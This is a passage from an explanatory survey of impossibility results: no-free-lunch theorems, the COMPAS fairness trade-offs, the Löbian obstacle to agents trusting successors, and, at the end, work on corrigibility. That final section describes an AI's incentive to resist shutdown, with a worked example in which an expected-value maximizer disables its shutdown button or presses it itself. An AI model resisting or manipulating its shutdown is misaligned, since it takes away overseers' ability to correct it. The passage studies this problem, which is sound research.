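Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner cannot acquire a bias from past problems without prior assumptions. Each past problem can be treated as a single input, with its complete solution as the label. The counting argument then applies again, so if all sequences of problems are equally likely, the solved ones give no information about the next. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour is related to this result. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point about statistics, that any procedure for checking whether one's assumptions are adequate relies on further assumptions.

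No-free-lunch reasoning also applies to evolution, as a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues illustrates. Each creature is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and it survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's question. If the population starts with every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days have answered three questions correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives the fourth. They suggest that real evolution did better because simple mechanisms form more often by chance, so the starting population was not uniform.

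They argue that the only known answer is a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all possible programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Measure a predictor's loss by adding up $\log_2(1/p)$ over the data, where $p$ is the probability it gave to each thing that happened. If some program of length $\ell$ bits has loss $L$, the mixture's loss is at most

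$$L+\ell,$$

however long the data are. No computer can run this method, because of the halting problem. Program length also depends on the programming language, so Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs consult everything the learner already knows. Another predictor can then do much better only if its code already contains information about the data.

This workaround weakens the requirement, because the mixture is guaranteed only to predict almost as well as any method the learner could realistically have used. In a random world, all of those methods would fail, and so would the mixture. The evidence that current AI systems approximate Solomonoff's method is still preliminary, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge.

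Others have changed the premises of the theorem. In a textbook version, every learner with too little training data fails on some combination of rule and input distribution. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that this version does not apply if the inputs are known to be concentrated on relatively few possibilities, and proves one that covers this case.

### A known point made exact

The no-free-lunch theorems did very little to change the direction of research. David Hume had argued in 1739 that past experience gives no logical reason to expect the future to resemble it, and *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell among the works that showed learning without bias to be futile. Wolpert made the point exact and extended it to every possible learner. Researchers didn't have to give up any assumption, because nobody had wanted to learn in a uniformly random world.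 Wolpert and Macready's own paper explained how to get around the limit by building knowledge of the problem into the algorithm, and serious practitioners were already doing that.

Machine learning later moved toward more general methods, contrary to any reading of the theorems as advice to build specialized learners. Convolutional networks and then transformers replaced methods designed by hand for one task, and transformers now handle text, images and tables. It remains impossible to guarantee, without any assumptions, that a learner will beat chance on unseen cases.

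The theorems are still useful for testing explanations. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that histograms can also approximate any function, which is often given as the reason neural networks work well, and that a learner that can fit anything still needs some basis for choosing one fit over another.

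## The fairness impossibility results (2016) and research on algorithmic fairness

A learning program can predict well overall and still make different mistakes about different groups of people. In 2016, researchers proved that an imperfect prediction cannot meet several natural standards of equal treatment at once if the groups differ in how often the predicted event happens. They were responding to a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some researchers then argued for one standard over the others or relaxed them all slightly, while others asked whether courts should act on such predictions at all.

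### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire about matters such as earlier arrests, work and housing. It does not ask about race. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and gives these results:

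| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk.

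Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in a statement now on the website of its successor, equivant, as *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence relied on predictive value. A higher-risk label was right about equally often for both races, so a judge could read it the same way for both. Other critics of the charge pointed to calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group. COMPAS roughly meets that standard too. ProPublica answered that the score might serve judges well but looked much worse to the defendants it had wrongly labelled.

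ProPublica's data wrongly included some reoffenders whose two-year follow-up period had not ended, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the base rates and predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in errors remains.

### Why the standards conflict

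The measures in the table are linked by simple arithmetic. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $pN$ reoffenders, and the score correctly flags $pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If the predictive value is PPV, each correct flag comes with $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones on average. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

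$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) used this identity to show that if a score has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception is a score whose flags are always right, because it has no false positives in either group.

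Suppose 50 people reoffend in one group of 100, and 20 reoffend in another group of 100. The score misses 30% of reoffenders in both groups, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 35 reoffenders and 15 others, so the false positive rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. In the second it flags 14 reoffenders and 6 others, so the false positive rate is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%.

Given the base rates in ProPublica's data, if COMPAS had had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Northpointe could have used different cutoffs to shift some of the imbalance from one kind of error to the other, but it could not have removed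 the imbalance while keeping the predictive values equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores expressed as probabilities. They required a stricter form of calibration, in which, for example, exactly 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% must reoffend. They also required the average score among reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and the average score among non-reoffenders to be the same in both groups.

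Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If non-reoffenders have average score $x$ and reoffenders have average score $y$, then

$$(1-p)x+py=p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)x=p(1-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, this equation can hold for both groups only if $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. The three requirements are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, whether an algorithm or a judge assigns the scores.

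These theorems take the recorded outcomes as given. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the base rates in the data will differ even if the true rates are the same. Similar conflicts arise outside prediction. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that several ways of judging whether groups benefit equally from a resource are incompatible, and compares the result to Arrow's theorem.

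### Choosing one standard

While others were proving these theorems, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro separately showed how to equalize both error rates across groups, without requiring that a score mean the same thing for each group. Their method applies different cutoffs to an existing score for different groups and randomizes some decisions where necessary.

If the second group in the example had the same error rates as the first, the score would flag 14 reoffenders and 24 of the 80 others. Only 37% of the people it flagged would reoffend, compared with 70% in the first group, so a judge who knew this would have good reason to take the label less seriously for the second group. In the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warned that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For example, a court could raise one group's false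 positive rate to match another's by detaining more harmless members of that group.

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Suppose people receive coins at random, each labelled with its probability of landing heads, and then go at random to room A or room B. The best way to predict whose coin will land heads is to choose the coins labelled above 50%, which Hedden argues is not unfair to either room. Room A has twelve coins labelled 75% and eight labelled 12.5%, and room B has ten labelled 60% and ten labelled 40%. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, half of those in each room land heads. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The share of heads predictions that are correct also differs, at 75% and 60%, because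 the coins in room B are harder to predict.

Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, only calibration holds in this example. Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness, though violating one may be evidence that something is wrong.

However, a room has no history of oppression and does not influence how coins land. Hedden acknowledges these differences but answers that one fair case is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. That is true, but it does not settle whether a court should accept unequal error rates between races. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics argue that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the criteria he rejects may be necessary for those systems.

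Calibration is also a weak safeguard. In the example with two groups, a score that gives everyone in the first group 50% and everyone in the second 20% is perfectly calibrated, although it ignores everything about a person except their group. A court that detained everyone with a score above 40% would jail all of the first group and none of the second.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes nearly the opposite view to Hedden. Hellman argues that predictive value concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them, and therefore looks at the ratio of a system's false positive rate to its false negative rate. For COMPAS this ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones, so its errors tended to be too harsh on black defendants and too lenient on white ones. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect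 unfairness, not as unfairness itself. That caution is justified, because the ratio is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B, though nobody in either room is treated unfairly.

### Calibration for many overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated for several groups and still be badly wrong where those groups overlap. Suppose it gives everyone a 50% chance of reoffending, but the actual rate is 70% for young women and for older men, and 30% for young men and for older women. If these four groups are the same size, the score is calibrated for women, men, the young and the old, but it is 20 points off the actual rate in each of the four.

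In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, *multicalibration*. The developer lists many groups, which may overlap, and the score must be approximately calibrated for each. Their algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores in which the predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats until it finds none.

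The process has to stop because each correction makes the predictions more accurate. If the average error is $\delta$ for a share $\mu$ of all people, correcting it lowers the mean squared error by $\mu\delta^2$. If every prediction starts at 50%, the mean squared error starts at 0.25. If the algorithm only corrects errors of at least 10 points that affect at least 1% of people, each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.0001, so it needs at most 2,500 corrections.

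Suppose the list of groups also included people with no earlier arrests, and they reoffended less often than others. Multicalibration would then rule out the score based only on group membership. But it protects only groups that someone has listed and that are large enough to measure, and searching a very large collection of groups for errors can be as hard as the original learning problem. It also doesn't resolve ProPublica's complaint, because even the most accurate possible score will usually have unequal error rates if the base rates differ.

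Multicalibration has also proved useful beyond fairness. In 2021 Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues showed that users of a multicalibrated score can decide how to weigh false alarms against missed cases after the score has been trained. Without retraining it, they will do almost as well as with the best model of a given type trained for that weighting.

### Accepting small violations

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few practitioners need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value each to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. They found that many combinations of rates are then possible when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

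They also looked for such cases in five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and American census data. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups, asking whether they could select some number of people, 70% of them correctly, and stay within the margins. This was impossible in only three combinations. It was easier when base rates were near 50%. In one task with a gap of 21 points, selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people worked, but no selection worked for a German exam where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

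However, Bell and colleagues chose these selections knowing the actual outcomes. Their result proves that a fair selection exists, but they leave open whether a model could find it from the information available beforehand.

A margin in percentage points also becomes easy to meet when a score flags few people. Suppose the score in the two-group example flagged only 14% of reoffenders in each group and still had a predictive value of 70%. The false positive rates would be 6% and 1.5%, which are within the margin even though one is four times the other. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that allowing small violations does not help much if the margin is proportional. The smaller the permitted differences, the closer the data must come to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

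The appropriate margin depends on the decision. A difference of a few points may be tolerable when a school offers extra tutoring, but a court that allowed the same difference in detention decisions could jail several times as many harmless people from one group as from another.

Another option is to weaken calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. With spanning alone, however, a judge could no longer assume that a given score implies the same risk in each group.

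### Doubts about prediction itself

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a perfectly accurate score, which would satisfy both theorems' requirements, could be unjust. If discrimination has left black defendants in conditions that make crime more likely, a court that detains everyone at high risk will jail them at a higher rate, however accurate its predictions are. Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness because it is limited to the moment of decision, and contrasts it with "substantive" fairness, which also takes into account how the groups came to differ and what happens to people with a bad score.

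This suggests two kinds of reform. Governments can reduce the difference in base rates, for example by improving access to education and housing. They can also make a high score less harmful by detaining fewer people or offering support instead of jail. According to Green, several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for minor and non-violent offences, with no increase in reoffending.

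As Green accepts, neither reform removes the mathematical conflict while base rates differ. Reducing that difference could take decades, and judges must decide cases now. If a high score leads to help instead of jail, the people harmed by errors are those who needed help but were rated low. Green's proposal is therefore best understood as a way to reduce the harm that errors cause, since wrongly offering someone support does far less damage than wrongly jailing them.

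*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives evidence that the properties of a score reveal little about its effects. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, rather than because of the score itself. In another study, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people at such risk. If that is right, courts should not use these scores to detain people, whichever fairness standard the scores meet.

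### Audits, laws and language models

Bell and colleagues suggest that the theorems narrowed the field because people who believed they could not satisfy several fairness standards at once often designed audits and corrections around just one. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, also thinks attention became too narrow, but he gives other reasons. In his view, comparing groups gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem, lawyers a link to existing discrimination law, and companies something they could fix without deeper reform.

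Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One such product gave a job applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video, an effect that an audit would miss if it only compared groups.

Hiring audits draw more on older law than on the theorems. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* notes that practitioners often use this figure as a test of legal compliance, although it does not establish discrimination in law. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and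 these also compare selection rates, not error rates or calibration. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had published an audit.

Lawmakers have not settled on any of the fairness standards in the theorems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify which measure to use. In the United States, the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral as written but disadvantage one group, the cases where selection statistics matter most.

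The impossibility theorems often don't apply to fairness tests for language models. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan attached different names to otherwise identical résumés and had language models rank them for job openings. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. Differences in base rates cannot justify this preference, because only the names differed.

Such tests cover one use at a time, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that none of the standard definitions of fairness can be applied to such a model as a whole, because there are too many combinations of users, groups and tasks. This is an argument about practical difficulty, not an impossibility theorem, and particular uses can still be tested. Another difficulty is that treating everyone identically is not always right.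 In 2025 Angelina Wang and colleagues tested models on questions whose correct answers depend on the group, such as questions about laws that treat groups differently. They found that common methods for reducing bias can make models worse at answering them.

Research on fairness has broadened since 2016. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a field that spans philosophy, computer science and law. The field includes complaints that don't compare groups, such as the complaint that a system wrongs everyone it judges. Some of this work began as a direct response to the theorems. Narayanan nevertheless thinks that the fairness movement has prevented little harm, apart from a few successes such as Amazon scrapping a résumé screener biased against women.

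The theorems redirected the field over the following years. Hellman and Hedden asked which standards matter, Bell and colleagues gave up exact equality, and Green stopped treating the prediction as the only thing to change. Hardt and colleagues' method, which does without calibration, appeared at the same time as the theorems, so it was not a response to them. When groups have different base rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have the same average across groups for reoffenders and the same average across groups for non-reoffenders, a limit that matters most where a wrong prediction can put someone in jail.

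## The Löbian obstacle (2013) and research on agents that trust their successors

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied it to AI alignment. They asked how an AI system could be sure that an improved version of itself would keep pursuing the same goals, and found that a system relying on proof cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. They called this the Löbian obstacle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found, spent years looking for ways around it.

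### Löb's theorem and the successor

It seems harmless for a formal system $F$ to trust its own proofs, that is, to prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" for any sentence $P$. Löb's theorem states that if $F$ contains enough arithmetic, it can prove

$$\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner P\urcorner)\rightarrow P$$

only if it already proves $P$.

This follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose $F$ proves the formula above, and add $\neg P$ to $F$ as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that $F$ does not prove $P$. It also proves that if $F$ does not prove $P$, adding $\neg P$ cannot cause a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. So $\neg P$ contradicts $F$, which means that $F$ proves $P$.

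Now take an agent that performs an action only after proving in $F$ that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster. It cannot work out in advance what the successor will do, or it would hardly need one. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in $F$ for everything it does. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it needs to prove, for every action $b$,

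$$\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner b\text{ is safe}\urcorner)\rightarrow b\text{ is safe}.$$

If $F$ proved this for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe. Since $F$ can presumably prove that some actions are dangerous, it would be inconsistent.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $F_1$ be $F$ with added axioms to the effect that whatever $F$ proves is true, let $F_2$ add the same axioms about $F_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $F_3$ can approve a successor that uses $F_2$, which can approve one that uses $F_1$, which can approve one that uses $F$. The chain ends at $F$, so an AI system that started with $F_{100}$ could replace itself only a hundred times, and each replacement would be able to prove less than the one before.

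### Keeping trust from running down

One of the partial solutions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, due to Benya Fallenstein, uses a single system with an extra symbol $\kappa$, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. For each formula $\varphi$, the system has the axiom that if $\kappa>0$ and the system proves $\varphi(\kappa)$, then $\varphi(\kappa-1)$ is true.

Suppose the goal is to avoid disaster for the next $\kappa$ steps. The successor will act only if it can prove that its action is safe for $\kappa$ steps. The first agent may then conclude that the action is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. Its own safe step brings the total to $\kappa$, which is what it had to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way and with the same axioms, so trust no longer weakens with each successor.

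The axioms are also consistent. They require nothing if $\kappa$ is 0, so everything the system proves about $\kappa$ is true of 0. This is exactly what the axioms require if $\kappa$ is 1, so they hold for 1 too, and the same argument extends to every whole number.

The weakness is that the agent cannot rule out that $\kappa$ is 0. This doesn't matter when the goal is to avoid something, because nothing can go wrong in zero steps. But an agent that has to get a button pressed within $\kappa$ steps cannot leave the pressing to its successor, because if $\kappa$ is 0 the successor has no time to do it.

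Some limit of this kind is necessary. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that an agent with complete trust in its successors might never press the button. It can prove that its successor will ensure the button is eventually pressed, so waiting seems fine, and every later successor reasons the same way.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) drops a different premise, that the successor acts. The paper can handle the problem if the second agent only proves theorems and the first takes all the actions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. The restriction removes much of the reason for building a successor, though an assistant that only proves theorems could still be very useful.

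### From proof to probability

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Researchers pursuing several approaches therefore stopped requiring certainty.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász started from a related theorem of Alfred Tarski's, which shows that a consistent system containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. They replaced truth with probability. Let $\mathbb{P}$ assign a probability to every sentence, and let the language contain a symbol $P$ for this same function. They proved that a coherent $\mathbb{P}$ exists for which, whenever $a$ and $b$ are rational numbers,

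$$a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\quad\text{implies}\quad\mathbb{P}\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

Let $S$ be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of $S$ is below ½". If $\mathbb{P}(S)$ were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to $S$ itself. If $\mathbb{P}(S)$ were above ½, the system would assign $S$ probability 0. So $\mathbb{P}(S)$ must be exactly ½. This causes no contradiction, because the system represents its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin and cannot determine whether $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is slightly below ½.

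MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The result was an advance in logic, but its proof shows only that such a function exists. No computer can calculate the function, and the result doesn't specify how an agent should choose actions.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which drop the assumption that an agent has only an ordinary computer. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program that uses random numbers will output 1 with a probability above $p$, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask about itself with $p=½$ and then do the opposite of the answer. Because the oracle is allowed to answer at random in borderline cases, it says yes half the time and the program outputs 1 half the time, which avoids a contradiction.

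Agents with such an oracle can reason about a world that contains other agents as powerful as they are. When they play a game against each other, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own strategy. But no computer can implement the oracle exactly. An agent that can look up what its successor will do also doesn't have to trust that successor, so this approach leaves out the hard part of the original problem.

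Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer could run it, but far too slowly for it to be useful. For example, a sensible probability that a distant digit of $\pi$ is 7 is 10% until someone calculates the digit. The probabilities work like prices in a market where simple programs bet on statements. The prices must prevent any program that runs in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

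The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell you a set of bets that is sure to lose you money. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that this assumes the bookmaker knows exactly what you know. A bookmaker who has calculated for longer can always take your money, and logical induction requires only that this not be easy.

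A logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it is told that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 70%, it will, roughly speaking, give the statement at least 70% now. It also learns to expect that no proof up to a given length, even a very long one, will derive a contradiction from its axioms. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the inductor expects this consistency without proving it.

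This is the closest anyone has come to self-trust in belief, but it does not extend to action. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and early probabilities can be almost anything. Abram Demski and colleagues also say that the framework does not support the decision theory they want to use. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto added conditions and obtained a version that Demski and colleagues describe as not very good.

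### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2014, Bárász and colleagues studied one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

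Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Let $C$ be the statement that they both cooperate. If $C$ is provable, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate. $F$ can prove this implication, "if $C$ is provable, then $C$". By Löb's theorem, $F$ then proves $C$, so both copies cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, because a reliable system cannot prove that such a program cooperates.

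A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that look only at proofs up to some length $k$. His proof relied on four assumptions about how efficiently the system handles its own proofs, including that confirming a proof of length $\ell$ inside the system takes a proof of length proportional to $\ell$. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound on that length is enough, and that two copies of the program cooperate for every $k$ above some threshold.

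Löb's theorem helps here because proving that they will cooperate causes the programs to cooperate, whereas proving that an action is safe does not make it safe.

### Do real systems need proofs?

The obvious objection is that real AI systems don't rely on proofs. A language model calculates its output without first proving anything, and developers replace it with a new model after running tests. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued more carefully that even an agent that relies on proofs has to start from assumed probabilities, for instance about how far it can trust its observations and memory. A proof about the outside world is then no more reliable than a statistical calculation based on the same assumptions.

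One reply is that small risks add up. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling a system's goals, the chance that a million rewrites will spoil them is about 63%. Someone who expects an AI system to rewrite itself that often will want more than good test results. This is a fair point, but a proof removes only errors in the program, not wrong assumptions, as seL4's developers know.

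A better reply is that proof was only the simplest model of a reasoner with confidence in its own conclusions, and the difficulty also arises in other models. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy, economics and computer science become inconsistent once they include sentences about the agent's own beliefs. Several of them assume that an agent knows that whatever it knows is true, and Löb's theorem makes this assumption dangerous. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

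The objection still holds against any claim that Löb's theorem limits current systems. It leaves open the question of when one reasoner has good grounds to trust another that it cannot predict, and the theorem does not settle that question for reasoners that deal in probabilities.

### Why MIRI left the subject

Work on the Löbian obstacle was part of a larger program. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list reasoning about smarter successors alongside decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics and realistic models of the world. MIRI (2024) says it concentrated on this agenda from 2013 and turned to a more engineering-heavy one in 2017. Soares described the newer work as approaching the same sort of problem "from new angles", and MIRI said in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would now share less of its research.

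In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was referring to that newer program, though people sometimes take his remark as a verdict on the earlier mathematics. MIRI continued to support a small Agent Foundations team.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, and the public and politicians proved more willing than expected to listen to warnings about extinction. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team. Yudkowsky and Soares increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

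MIRI was not short of money. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, and at the end of 2024 it still had reserves for just over two years. It put its spending at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. The researchers who had to leave, however, needed funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski reported having been out of a job for over a month and not yet having a grant.

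MIRI does not mention Löb's theorem in any of its explanations. The theorem may have contributed indirectly by making self-trust a harder problem, so that ten years of work produced less. But the researchers had found partial ways around it by the end of 2013, and after that they were held up by the difficulty of describing realistic agents at all. The rise of language models is the better explanation, because it shortened the time MIRI thought it had and because nobody had used this theory to design those models.

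### Self-trust in 2025 and 2026

Demski carried on and found funding for both years. Demski and colleagues proved what seem to be the first theorems on self-trust for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads they ask it for \$10, and on tails they give it \$100, but only if it would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays even after the coin has landed heads, when it can only lose money by paying, because the policy of paying is worth \$45 on average.

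An agent has little reason to rewrite itself if it already acts as it would have committed itself to act. The theorem is nearly trivial for a version that chooses its whole policy at once, because it leaves no later choices for which it would have to trust a future self. A version that makes each choice separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button on two occasions and can't remember the first occasion during the second. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too, so it can end up with \$5 instead of \$10.

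Demski and colleagues proved that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that such problems don't arise and several other premises hold. One premise is that each modification changes only a single future response. Another is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and acknowledge how strong this second premise is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes it by allowing errors in the agent's estimates, as long as the average error approaches zero as the agent learns.

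According to the *Understanding Trust Project Update* by Abram Demski, who now works at AFFINE, a second paper also drops the assumption that modifications are a special class of action whose effects are certain. Instead, it gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Demski's page at MATS, an AI safety training program, describes a turn away from perfecting decision theory. The new model has two logical inductors, one representing human science and philosophy and the other representing AI, and is used to study when the first should trust the second.

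Because of Löb's theorem, researchers working on self-trust turned within a year from proofs to probabilities and weaker kinds of proof. MIRI later dropped the subject for other reasons, and a handful of people continued the work. No one can build a consistent agent that acts only on proofs in one formal system and can prove, without checking each action, that an equally strong successor will always be right.

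## Negative results on the shutdown problem (2015 onward) and the study of corrigibility

If nobody can prove that an AI system's successor will be safe, people will at least want to be able to switch that successor off. But a system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can usually achieve more while running. In 2015 researchers at MIRI and Oxford showed that several obvious ways of removing this reason fail. In 2024 the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley derived the problem from a short list of assumptions about preferences, then tried to solve it by dropping one of them.

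### Five requirements and a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it. They studied the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and looked for an agent that meets five requirements:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent people from pressing the button.
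- It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- It builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and being shut down early at 0. Someone will press its shutdown button with probability 0.1, and disabling the button reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of $0.9\times10=9$, and disabling it has an expected value of $10-0.5=9.5$, so an agent that maximizes expected value will disable it.

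The designers could reward the agent for shutting down. With a reward of $r$, leaving the button alone is worth $9+0.1r$, so the agent gains nothing by disabling it if $r$ is at least 5. But if $r$ is too high, the agent gains by causing its own shutdown. Suppose it can also press the button itself, with a penalty of 0.5. With a reward of 12, pressing is worth 11.5 and leaving the button alone only 10.2. Any reward between 5 and 10.5 works here, but the range narrows as the penalty for interfering with the button shrinks, and with no penalty, only a reward of exactly 10 works.

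The right reward also changes as the agent's prospects change. If it finds a way to make the task worth 20, a reward of 10 is too low. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, first described in 2010, therefore recalculates the reward for each action. Let $U_N$ be the agent's utility function for normal operation and $U_S$ its utility function for shutdown. If someone presses the button after action $a$, the agent gets $U_S+f(a)$, where

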